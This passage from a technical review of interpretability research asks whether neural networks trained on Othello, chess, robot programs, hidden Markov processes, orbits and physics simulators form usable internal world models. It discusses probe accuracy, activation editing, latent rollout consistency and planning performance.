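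"Emergent World Representations" tested whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves. The experiment changed one square at a time, using gradient descent to adjust the activations at each of the last five layers until the probe reported the altered board. For an altered board with N legal moves, the error was the number of illegal moves among the network's top N predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. The average error was 0.12 over 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. Over 1,000 boards that legal play can never reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive because the network could not have learned what to do on those boards from similar positions in training.

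### "Mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white

The representation turned out to be linear. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda noticed a neuron that responded to one arrangement of colours on odd moves and to the reverse arrangement on even moves. This suggested that the network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The network predicts both players' moves, and the rules are the same for each player when discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of by colour.

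Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, measured the difference on a network of the same size. Linear probes were 75 to 76 per cent accurate at every layer with colour labels, but with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" their accuracy rose from 90.8 per cent at the first layer to 99.5 per cent at the last three.

Writing the labels as numbers shows why. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then the product c = mt is +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white.

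| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black (t = +1) | Mine (m = +1) | Black (c = +1) |
| Black (t = +1) | Theirs (m = −1) | White (c = −1) |
| White (t = −1) | Mine (m = +1) | White (c = −1) |
| White (t = −1) | Theirs (m = −1) | Black (c = +1) |

Colour therefore depends on whether m and t are equal, which a linear probe cannot compute, as in the earlier example with two yes-or-no variables. When the four combinations of m and t are equally common, c is uncorrelated with either variable, so the best linear prediction of colour from them has an R² of 0. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes used their hidden layer to compute the product of m and t. When black is always to move, t is constant and colour is a linear function of m. Nanda's linear probes were nearly perfect when trained on only odd or only even moves.

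The first linear probes therefore failed because of how the experimenters described the board. Colour and turn together carry the same information as ownership and turn, so a low linear probe score for one description is weak evidence that the network lacks the state.

### What decoding can prove when the moves determine the board

Decoding the board can show that the network has done part of the computation from moves to board, but not that it has information its input lacks, because the moves determine the board completely. A linear probe cannot trace lines of trapped discs, and small nonlinear probes failed on an untrained network, so the trained network must have computed who owns each disc and stored the result in an accessible form.

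Per-square accuracy also overstates how often a probe recovers the whole board. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with 99.5 per cent accuracy would get all 64 squares right only 73 per cent of the time. The best nonlinear probe, with 98.3 per cent accuracy, would do so 33 per cent of the time. Real errors probably cluster, which would leave more boards fully correct.

A list of moves determines the board only if the rules are fixed. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and variants with other rules. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs, so many lists of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Linear probes could read the board for each game. The probe directions for matching features, such as "C3 is mine", had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between the two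 games in the early and later layers. For a more distant variant that deletes trapped discs, the similarity to ordinary Othello was about 0.67. Even so, editing the activations with directions learned from one game changed the predicted moves in the other nearly as well as using directions learned from that other game. A successful edit therefore does not show that the network keeps a separate board for the probe's training game.

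Another mixture combined Othello with a copy in which the symbols for the squares were scrambled. The raw directions for the two versions were unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but a rotation raised it to 0.98. Fitting a rotation to random directions already gives 0.68, so the 0.98 is less striking than it looks. Chawla and colleagues got more convincing evidence by fitting a single rotation on some games and applying it to the activations for others. When they did this at any layer except the last, the network predicted the scrambled game's moves almost perfectly. A single network can therefore store the same state in rotated forms.

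Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Each move only had to be legal, so we would expect an error rate of at most about 0.2 per cent if the models handled the second move as well as the first. They seem to handle positions created by their own moves less well than positions from the test games.

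This replication confirms that many architectures can learn the rules, but its evidence about the board is less direct. Yuan and Søgaard fitted linear maps between the models' activations instead of training a probe for each square, and found high similarities, such as 93 per cent between GPT-2 and BART. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But agreement between networks is statistical identifiability, and the networks could agree on something other than the true board. The compared models had also trained on only 20,000 games. When those games were random, the models still chose illegal moves 24 to 38 per cent of the time, so their similarity cannot show that they had all learned an accurate board.

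### Edits that fail despite accurate probes

Several follow-up studies found that editing a network's board representation works less reliably than reading it. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although probes there read the board almost perfectly. The network may already have used the board by then, leaving a copy that no later step uses. The same study trained a one-layer network that made legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes could read much of its board, but editing the board did not change the moves as expected. This is unsurprising because only the output map follows the single layer, which leaves little computation to turn an edited board into new legal moves.

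In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin found that adding a probe's direction at a single layer could work almost perfectly but also have side effects. In one position, turning the disc on A1 from white to black should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the network gave a low probability to the legal move B4. Probes showed that the edit had also flipped the disc on B2, and the network's predictions were consistent with that board. Either the network's directions for the two squares overlap, or the probe for A1 had partly relied on B2 because the squares are correlated. Retraining the probe on positions where A1 and B2 are uncorrelated would test the second explanation.

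Baldwin also trained a network on games in which the players favoured one corner of the board. Probes identified the favoured corner with 99 per cent accuracy, but probes on a network trained only on unbiased games reached 93 per cent, because a corner with many discs is likely to be the favoured one. Without this baseline, the 99 per cent score would have made the network's representation of the players' preferences look much cleaner. Steering along the probe's direction sometimes changed the network's first choice but never fully reversed its preference, and it immediately disturbed the network's encoding of the board.

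### Pins in a chess network

A network trained on chess moves also seems to have an internal representation of the board that can be edited. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, report that edits succeeded 88 per cent of the time with linear probes and 41 per cent with sparse autoencoders. More abstract chess concepts are harder to test because they tend to occur alongside many other features of a position.

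*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) examines absolute pins in a 270-million-parameter transformer that evaluates chess moves without searching ahead. A piece is absolutely pinned when moving it would expose its own king to an enemy rook, bishop or queen. A linear probe detected pins much better than three baselines: a probe on a plain encoding of the pieces' positions, a probe on an untrained network, and a probe with random labels. The first two comparisons show that training made pins easier for a linear probe to detect.

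The study then edited the network's activations along the difference between the average activations for positions with and without a pin. This changed the network's estimates of move quality. Such a result would usually count as evidence that the network uses its representation of pins, especially if edits along random directions had less effect.

The researchers also tried a placebo direction for a broader concept: a king and an enemy rook, bishop or queen on the same line, whether or not a piece is pinned between them. At the same strength, the placebo had a larger effect, although the two directions were almost at right angles. The network may therefore respond to such alignments in general, or to many meaningful directions. A random-direction control cannot distinguish these possibilities from a specific response to pins.

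The size of the effect also depended on how the researchers measured it. The network sorts its estimates into buckets, and edits often moved an estimate to a different bucket but rarely changed the recommended move. A small shift near a boundary can change the bucket, while the recommended move changes only if another move's estimate becomes higher. The probe worked best at a different layer from the one where edits had the most effect, both in this network and in one with 9 million parameters. Overall, the evidence shows that pins are linearly decodable and that editing the direction has some effect, but it does not establish that pins have a distinct role in choosing moves.

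*Fork around and find out part 3* (2026) describes a similar reversal in the interpretation of Maia-3, another chess transformer. Earlier interventions had suggested that one attention head detects knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. More careful tests showed that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

### Programs with the meanings of the commands swapped

An untrained network can serve as a baseline in these games, but it differs from a trained one in more than whether it has learned the rules. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) designed a baseline that changes only the rules. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on a million short programs that move a robot around an 8 × 8 grid, using commands such as "move", "turn left" and "put marker". Each example contained the initial grid, the final grid and the program, but not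 the grids in between. The trained network wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new pairs of grids.

Jin and Rinard then trained probes to recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each command. Because the activations preserve the commands, a probe with hidden layers might learn to execute the program itself. To measure this, they permuted the meanings of "move", "turn left" and "turn right", calculated the robot's states under the new meanings, and trained new probes to recover those states from the same activations. Executing a program is equally hard under either set of meanings, so a probe that got its answers entirely by executing the program should do equally well on both.

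The reasoning is easy to write down. Let acc(P, Q) be the accuracy when the network learns from programs with meanings P and the probe learns states calculated with meanings Q. The contribution of the network's training is

acc(true, true) − acc(swapped, true)

Measuring the second term, acc(swapped, true), directly would require training another network. But the two sets of meanings are interchangeable, so it equals acc(true, swapped), which needs only a second probe. Jin and Rinard prove that the method also works for baselines that are not perfectly symmetrical, if they are at least as easy to probe in two specified ways. The random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task have no such guarantee.

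The table gives approximate percentages. Only states after 6 to 10 commands had appeared in training as final grids. The baseline is the raw accuracy minus the difference that the study attributes to the network.

| States probed | Hidden layers in probe | Raw accuracy | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 to 10 commands | 1 | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| After 6 to 10 commands | 2 | 51 | 36 | 15 |
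| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 commands | 1 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 commands | 2 | 58 | 51 | 7 |

The raw scores were higher for the states that never appeared as final grids, but the network's contribution was smaller. Early states may be easy to work out from the initial grid and a few commands. The network's contribution remained positive for linear probes and for probes trained on one group of states and tested on the other. The network had therefore learned something about the true meanings of the commands, though the probes could have achieved most of each raw score without it.

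The differences may understate what the network learned. The true and swapped states are sometimes the same, so a network that encodes the true states can also help a probe predict the swapped ones. The method also needs a plausible alternative to the true rules, which is difficult to find for many properties of natural language. Jin and Rinard illustrate this difficulty with a world in which "dog" is an adverb.

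### Hidden Markov processes

In a hidden Markov process, unlike in Othello and the grid world, the input usually does not determine the state. The process moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, and an observer sees only the symbols.

Suppose a machine has two states, A and B. It prints a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise prints a 0. After each symbol, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. If b is the probability that the machine is now in state A, given all the symbols so far, the probability that it prints a 1 next is 0.2 + 0.6b. If it does print a 1, Bayes' rule and the chance of a switch give the new probability:

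b′ = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8b / (0.2 + 0.6b)

| Symbols so far | Probability of state A | Likelier state | Best prediction for a 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Neither | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.74 | A | 0.64 |
| 1, 1 | 0.84 | A | 0.70 |
| 1, 0 | 0.43 | B | 0.46 |

A network cannot encode the true state exactly, because either state can produce the same symbols. Encoding only the more likely state would not be enough either, because the sequences "1" and "1, 1" both favour A but require different predictions. A network that treated A as certain would always predict a 1 with probability 0.8, which is too high because the probability of A stays below 0.88 even after an endless run of 1s. An ideal predictor therefore needs to encode b or something equivalent to it.

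After "1, 1", no probe for the true state can be right more than 84 per cent of the time on average, however good the network is. An experimenter who scored the network only against the true state could therefore mistake uncertainty in the data for a failure of the network. The probe should instead recover b, which the experimenter can calculate for every sequence from the machine's known probabilities.

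Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this for machines with three to five states. They call the list of probabilities over states a belief state, η. If T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j, then seeing x changes the belief state to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

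where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For one process, called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on its symbols and used linear regression to predict the belief states from the final layer's 64 activations. The predicted points reproduced the fractal.

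Regression can fit unlikely patterns, so they ran several controls. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. It also appeared in held-out sequences when they fitted the regression to only a fifth of the data. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle. These results rule out the possibility that the regression merely reproduced the shape of its targets. They are broadly consistent with the theorem by Liu, Gong and colleagues, which links representations to the log probabilities of concepts.

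A second process tests whether the network stores more than its next prediction. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where the cycle begins should predict the second bit with 50:50 odds whatever the first bit was, but needs to remember the first bit to predict the third. Different belief states can therefore lead to the same next prediction. Distances between belief states in the network's representation matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The regression needed the activations of all layers together to recover these belief states, because the final layer had lost some distinctions that no longer mattered for the next symbol and no other single layer was enough.

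Optimal prediction doesn't require a linear representation. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without one, so the linearity they found is a result of training. Their experiments show that small transformers encode belief states. They did not edit those states or look for a mechanism that updates them, so their results leave open whether the networks use the states in the way the formula suggests.

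Othello is a special case of this theory. The moves determine the board, so the belief state assigns all the probability to one board. Two boards with the same legal moves now can lead to different legal moves later, so distinguishing them can help a model predict later moves.

### Applying a learned world to new tasks

A network that predicts well and has a readable state may still not use that state when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) with an inductive-bias probe. They fine-tune a trained network many times, each time on a small dataset whose answers depend only on the true state, and examine its answers to new inputs. For Othello, they randomly assign 0 or 1 to each board. If the network generalises from the board, it should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often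 give different answers for different boards.

On scales where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves gave no advantage on this test. The networks tended to treat different boards alike when the boards had the same legal moves. In another experiment, networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

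This is compatible with the accuracy of the linear probes. A linear probe can ignore everything in the activations except the board, whereas fine-tuning may also use the order of the moves or which moves are legal. The inductive-bias probe is therefore a much stricter test, closer to reverse prediction. A low score does not show that the board is absent from the activations or unused in ordinary play. The scores are still useful in practice, because networks with better scores also learned new tasks about the board more successfully, such as judging which colour has more discs.

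Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on planetary orbits. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 20 billion tokens of planets' positions in simulated solar systems, and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r² for two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ separated by distance r. An algorithm that searches for formulas found a different incorrect law in each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true state led to the correct law.

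Part of this comparison is unfair to the transformer, because only the comparison model was given the masses. A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly changes its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the positions contain almost no information about that mass. Even Jupiter shifts our sun by only about 0.005 astronomical units, and the network received positions in bins about 0.014 units wide. Acceleration, which is force divided by the planet's mass, would have been a better target. Still, a network that had inferred the sun's mass and the distance should have predicted forces that fall with the square of the distance, so the missing masses do not explain formulas that omit distance.

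In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure partly to those bins. The network began with an unrelated random vector for each of 7,000 bins per coordinate, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours, and it never fully did. A linear probe on the learned vectors recovered the true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and that imprecision makes it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces. In experiments with simple waves, using fewer bins or more data greatly improved how well the vectors captured the coordinates. Supplying the coordinates as continuous numbers avoided the problem, as long as training included some noise to stop small errors from building up.

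How much of the past the network could see then determined what it learned. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration. A network that sees only the last two positions has to calculate the acceleration, and Liu and colleagues found representations of force in networks with short contexts. With a long context, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton explained the ellipses. The long-context networks represented the orbit in this way. Both kinds of network can predict orbits well, but a probe for force alone could suggest that the second kind has no model of the orbit at all.

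## World models tested against the state of a physics simulator

The orbit-predicting transformers in the last section received the planets' positions as input. A network that learns from camera images has to infer positions from them, and usually speeds as well. In a physics simulator, an experimenter can read these quantities at every step and check separately whether a network has recovered the state, whether it predicts how actions change the state, and whether a planner can use those predictions. Several networks pass one of these checks and fail another.

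### Recovery of up to 4,096 variables

In a Gaussian world, the LeJEPA theorem guarantees recovery of the latent state up to a rotation or reflection. Klindt and colleagues first tested this on Gaussian variables scrambled with known functions. One function was a twist, much like the one described earlier, that leaves the distribution unchanged. An encoder trained on pairs of successive observations undid the twist up to a fixed rotation.

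Larger tests used an invertible neural network to mix 2 to 4,096 variables. LeJEPA recovered up to 2,048 variables with an R² above 0.999. At 4,096, R² fell to 0.66 with training batches of 256 examples and returned to 0.999 with batches of 1,024. LeJEPA uses each batch to test whether the representation is Gaussian, which is harder in more dimensions. InfoNCE, which trains a network to tell related pairs from unrelated ones, scored between 0.57 and 0.73 with 64 or more variables. Linear probes on the raw observations scored slightly higher than the best of these, so InfoNCE's results do not show that the encoder undid any of the mixing.

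The encoder's architecture matched the mixing network's, so it could represent the exact inverse. Klindt and colleagues could therefore attribute failures to training, but the test provides little evidence about whether an ordinary encoder can recover the state from camera images.

The theorem also assumes that the encoder has as many outputs as there are latent variables, and in practice nobody knows that number. In a test with eight variables, encoders with fewer outputs kept some of the variables intact and lost the rest, instead of compressing all eight. A probe for a lost variable would find little, although the training had worked as well as the encoder's size allowed. The right number can be estimated without the true state from the participation ratio,

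(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the representation along its i-th principal component. The ratio equalled the number of outputs up to eight and fell below it for wider encoders.

### Gaussian poses and a controller's recordings

Klindt and colleagues used a simulated environment called Reacher for the arm experiment described at the start. With Gaussian poses, R² was 0.67 when the correlation between successive poses was 0.3, and it rose to 0.95 at correlations of 0.9 and above. They then trained the same kind of encoder on recordings of a controller at work, pairing frames 1 to 64 steps apart.

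| Steps between frames | Correlation over that gap (shoulder, elbow) | R², angles to activations | R², probe for shoulder | R², probe for elbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000, 0.999 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.992, 0.982 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981, 0.963 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.915, 0.863 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The third column is the overall figure reported earlier, which never exceeds 0.5. Both probes can still score about 0.8, as a simple case shows. Suppose the angles have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, one activation is a linear function of their sum, and the other has no linear relation to either angle. The angles explain one activation completely and the other not at all, so the overall R² is 0.5. Each angle shares 80 per cent of its variance with the sum, so each probe has an R² of 0.8. If the joints moved independently, even refitted probes would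 score only 0.5.

The recordings break several of the theorem's assumptions. A controller that pursues goals keeps the arm in a small part of its range, so the angles are not Gaussian. The angles also wrap around at the joint limits, and the two joints drift at different rates. In a Gaussian world with unequal rates, the encoder still keeps both variables if the lower correlation exceeds the square of the higher one. In the table, this condition narrowly fails at a gap of 8 steps (0.982 against 0.992², or 0.984) but holds comfortably at 64 steps (0.863 against 0.837). The overall R² at 64 steps is still only 0.44, so unequal drift cannot be the whole explanation. In a separate experiment, Klindt and colleagues varied only the shape of the latent distribution, from heavy-tailed to uniform, and linear recovery was best for the Gaussian.

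Someone who tested LeJEPA only on Gaussian poses would probably have concluded that it recovers this arm's joint angles. But that test would have validated the method only for that kind of data, and the conclusion did not hold for other data. Klindt and colleagues advise collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk in every direction. This is easy in a simulator, but most robot logs and videos record purposeful behaviour.

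The difference also affected planning. Klindt and colleagues drew straight lines in the representation between 30 pairs of start and goal poses and retrieved the nearest recorded frame at each point along each line. The paths from the encoder trained on Gaussian poses were statistically indistinguishable from straight lines in the true joint angles, while those from the encoder trained on recordings were longer.

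### A definition that includes the dynamics

A planner needs more than a good representation of the present. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define a faithful world model as an encoder and a learned transition function that together meet two conditions. Let r be the representation, a the action, and F the function that predicts the next representation. After a short initial period in which the model gathers context:

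1. Prediction agrees with observation, so F(rₜ, aₜ) = rₜ₊₁.
2. Two moments with the same representation have the same true state.

Both conditions are necessary. An encoder that gave every image the same representation would satisfy the first perfectly, and an encoder that recovered the state exactly could still be paired with a useless transition function. Requiring both is stricter than the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which does not require a network to simulate actions.

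To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of an episode, then applies F repeatedly to the recorded actions for H steps without seeing any new observations. LRC is the R² between the predicted representation and the one that the encoder computes from the observations up to that step:

LRC(H) = R²(r_H, r̂_H)

where r̂_H is the prediction. A faithful model scores 1 at every horizon. For the second condition, they train nonlinear probes to recover each state variable.

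To show why both measurements are needed, the experimenters use three artificial models of CartPole, a task in which a cart moves along a rail to swing a pole upright. Nothing in these models is learned. The planner uses the simulator's own equations, and the experimenters add increasing amounts of noise to one component.

| Noise added to | Representation | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | LRC | Reward |
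|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The true state | Perfect | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Dynamics | The state after an invertible nonlinear mix | Poor even without noise | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Encoder | A noisy inversion of that mix | High | High | Collapses | Can stay high |

In the first model, the representation is the true state by construction, so the probes stay perfect however wrong the dynamics become, and no probe of the current state, linear or nonlinear, can detect the failure. In the third model, the dynamics are exact, but small errors in the encoded starting point grow over the rollout, which lowers LRC. A low LRC therefore does not show which component is at fault. The reward can stay high because the planner observes the world again after every action and never has to rely on a long prediction.

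### DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested three kinds of learned world model. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 also learns from rewards but does not reconstruct its observations. LeWorldModel (LeWM) learns to predict the next representation, with the same Gaussian regulariser as LeJEPA, and uses neither rewards nor reconstruction. They trained each model on Pendulum (swinging up a pole), CartPole and Reacher, once from images and once from the true state, with four random seeds. They tested the models on 1,000 episodes of random actions per environment.

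Nonlinear probes recovered positions well, with errors of 0 to 7 per cent in most conditions. On this scale, 100 per cent is the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. Velocity errors were higher, at 3 to 22 per cent, and models trained from images did consistently worse than those trained from the state. A single image does not show speed, so a network has to infer it from several frames. To test whether the need to infer speed explained the poor predictions, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained further CartPole models that received the true velocities along with the images.

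| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps (%) | Velocity error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2 | 2.3 |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8 | 9.5 |
| DreamerV3 | Images and velocities | 37.9 | 8.1 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4 | 1.2 |
| TD-MPC2 | Images | 29.6 | 11.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | Images and velocities | 80.8 | 1.9 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| LeWM | Images | 96.7 | 10.2 |
| LeWM | Images and velocities | 99.6 | 1.3 |

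Supplying the velocities closed most of the gap for TD-MPC2 at this horizon but did not help DreamerV3. DreamerV3's velocity probe barely improved, so the model seems to have made little use of the extra input.

LRC did not track success at the task. TD-MPC2 controlled the pole well from images despite its poor predictions. LeWM predicted ten steps ahead almost perfectly from images, but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 from the true state, out of a maximum of about 1,000. Swinging the pole up takes much longer than even the longest test, which covered 30 steps.

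A high LRC can also come from an easy test. A version of LeWM that received only one frame at a time had a velocity error of 130 per cent, worse than the control probe, yet its LRC after ten steps was 79 per cent. The test episodes start with almost no motion, so a model that has no information about speed loses little accuracy at first. Rollouts that began in mid-swing would be a harder test.

TD-MPC2 can succeed with poor predictions because it normally plans only three steps ahead and relies on a learned estimate of the value of the state it reaches. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its reward, value and policy components and planned with the transition function alone. With models trained from the true state, the new planner scored about 900 on both swing-up tasks, as much as the original controller. With models trained from images, it scored about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole.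 On Reacher, where looking one step ahead is enough, it solved the task with either input. The new planner evaluates predictions with a probe trained on random behaviour, so some of the loss on the swing-up tasks could come from the probe. The experiment is still good evidence that the value estimate had been compensating for inaccurate dynamics.

According to the paper's opening summary, none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This fits the models trained from images, but not the version of LeWM that received the true state on CartPole, which had an LRC of 99.9 per cent after 30 steps and did well at the task.

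Random actions take these models into states that their own controllers would avoid, which could make the test unfair. When the researchers repeated the test on each model's own behaviour, LRC was the same or lower in every case except LeWM trained from images on Reacher. That model's LRC collapsed within a few steps on random behaviour but levelled off near 70 per cent on its own behaviour. An experimenter would therefore call its dynamics poor or fairly good depending on the test data.

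A much larger TD-MPC2 model, which has 317 million parameters and learned 30 tasks from state inputs, shows the same mismatch between prediction and reward. Across the tasks, reward and LRC after 30 steps were uncorrelated. On several tasks, including most of those with a walking figure, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero. Its predictions were worse on tasks with more state variables.

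### Invertible mixing with no information lost

Velocities did not account for the whole difference between images and states. Images also depend on the state nonlinearly. To isolate this effect, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the camera with a fixed invertible network of one, two or three layers. They passed CartPole's five state variables through it and trained LeWM on the output, which contained exactly the same information as the true state.

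LeWM solved the task with one mixing layer but failed with two or three, and its LRC also fell. These failures cannot come from missing information, so the model must have trouble learning to undo the mixing or learning dynamics in the mixed coordinates. Position errors were about 0.5 per cent with one layer and just over 1.5 per cent with two. The version trained on images also failed, with an error slightly above 1 per cent. Most researchers would call any of these decoding results excellent. Velocity errors also rose with mixing, so the small position errors may not have caused the failures, but a position probe alone gives little indication of which model can control the pole.

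### PushT and distances between plans

LeWM's usual planner measures progress by distance in the representation. It encodes an image of the goal, predicts where many candidate action sequences would lead, and favours those whose final representation is closest to the goal's. These distances can be misleading even when a probe can recover every variable perfectly from the representation.

Suppose the task is to push a block to a target, and the state consists of the block's distance from its target and the pusher's distance from its own target. Plan A would leave the block 1 cm away and the pusher 3 cm away, for a combined distance of √10, or 3.2. This is better than plan B, which would leave the block 4 cm away and the pusher 1 cm away, for a combined distance of √17, or 4.1. If the representation stores the block's distance at half scale, the combined distances become 3.0 for plan A and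 2.2 for plan B, and the planner picks the wrong plan. A linear probe still has an R² of 1, since it only needs to double one number. The distances would have been preserved if the representation matched the state up to a rotation, but they need not be when it matches only up to an arbitrary linear map.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, studied this on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They sampled 64 candidate plans for each of 30 start and goal pairs, ran every plan in the simulator, and calculated the rank correlation between the planner's distances and the true distances to the goal. They also trained variants of LeWM with extra prediction tasks, which were to infer the action from two successive representations and to predict a demonstrator's next action from the representations of the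 current state and the goal. The planner never used the outputs of these tasks, so the tasks could help only by changing what the model learned.

| Training, one pass through the data | Rank correlation of plans | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.28 | 49.3 |
| With action inference | 0.42 | 64.0 |
| With action inference and goal-directed actions | 0.41 | 92.7 |
| LeWM without its Gaussian regulariser | 0.03 | 2.0 |

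The R² of linear probes for state, action and goal-directed action varied by at most 0.03 among the regularised models, while their success rates differed by up to 43 percentage points. The probes therefore did not detect whatever caused the difference in success. Without the regulariser, the representation partly collapsed, and the largest distance among the candidate plans was only about 0.5 per cent greater than the smallest. This left the planner with almost no basis for choosing a plan.

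Better ranking explains only part of the improvement. Adding goal-directed actions raised success from 64.0 to 92.7 per cent while the rank correlation stayed the same. Among the best plans at the end of the search, from which the planner makes its final choice, the correlation was close to zero for every model. One reason may be that the true distance weighted all seven state variables equally in their raw units, including the agent's velocity, so a smaller distance does not always mean the block is closer to being in place.

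The 43-point difference also comes from early in training. After ten passes through the data, the best variant reached 98.7 per cent and LeWM reached 96 per cent. Wang and colleagues trained each configuration once, so the results do not show how much success would vary between training runs. The comparison is still a clear example of models with indistinguishable probe results controlling the same system very differently.

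### TwoRoom and the choice of goals

The same network can get very different planning scores depending on the test. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt LeWM for TwoRoom, in which a dot moves between two rooms connected by a door. A linear probe recovered the dot's position with an R² of 0.998, in line with the original result.

Singh also ran the weights released by LeWM's developers, whose published materials describe two tests. In the first, the goal is the dot's position 25 frames later in a recorded episode, and the planner has 50 steps to reach it. The released model succeeded in 84 per cent of episodes, close to the 87 per cent its developers had reported. In the second, the goal is 100 frames ahead and the planner has 150 steps. The same model succeeded in 14 per cent of episodes. Singh also reran the fifty episodes from the first test with each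 episode's recorded target as the goal. The model succeeded in 8 per cent of them, although the planner had three times as many steps as in the first test.

In the test with distant goals, the planner usually had to reach the state where the policy that collected the data had stopped short of its own target. No recorded episode is longer than 101 frames, and most episodes of that length ended because that policy ran out of time. It had reached its target in only 91 of the 6,056 eligible episodes.

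More accurate prediction did not make distant goals easier to reach. The table compares the released model with two that Singh trained, one before and one after correcting several undocumented data-processing details. One-step error is measured relative to a forecast that nothing moves.

| Model | One-step error | Success, goal 25 frames ahead (%) | Success, goal 100 frames ahead, 50 steps (%) | Same, 150 steps (%) |
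|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 0.83 | 78 | 54 | 80 |
| Released model | 0.41 | 84 | 12 | 14 |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.12 | 94 | 20 | 26 |
| Random actions | – | 18 | 0 | 2 |

The least accurate predictor was by far the best at reaching distant goals. With 50 steps, the two more accurate models ended up farther from those goals, on average, than random actions did, because they tended to overshoot. Singh suggests that accurate models may lead the planner to commit to extreme actions, but did not test this. The earlier model also takes one frame at a time as input, while the others take three, and each of Singh's models comes from a single training run. Comparing only three models is not enough to determine which difference matters.

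For three training runs, Singh tested planning in a simplified 32-pixel copy of the environment. The copy looked almost the same to a person, but the encoder represented it very differently. Its representations of the copy lay a median of 61 units from the nearest representation of a real frame, whereas those of real frames lay about 2.4 units from one another. Planning in the copy was worse than random. The position probe did not reveal the problem, because Singh had evaluated it on frames from the real environment, where its R² was 0.99 throughout. Measuring the distance between test and training representations is easy and would have exposed the problem, and Singh now does this before every planning test.

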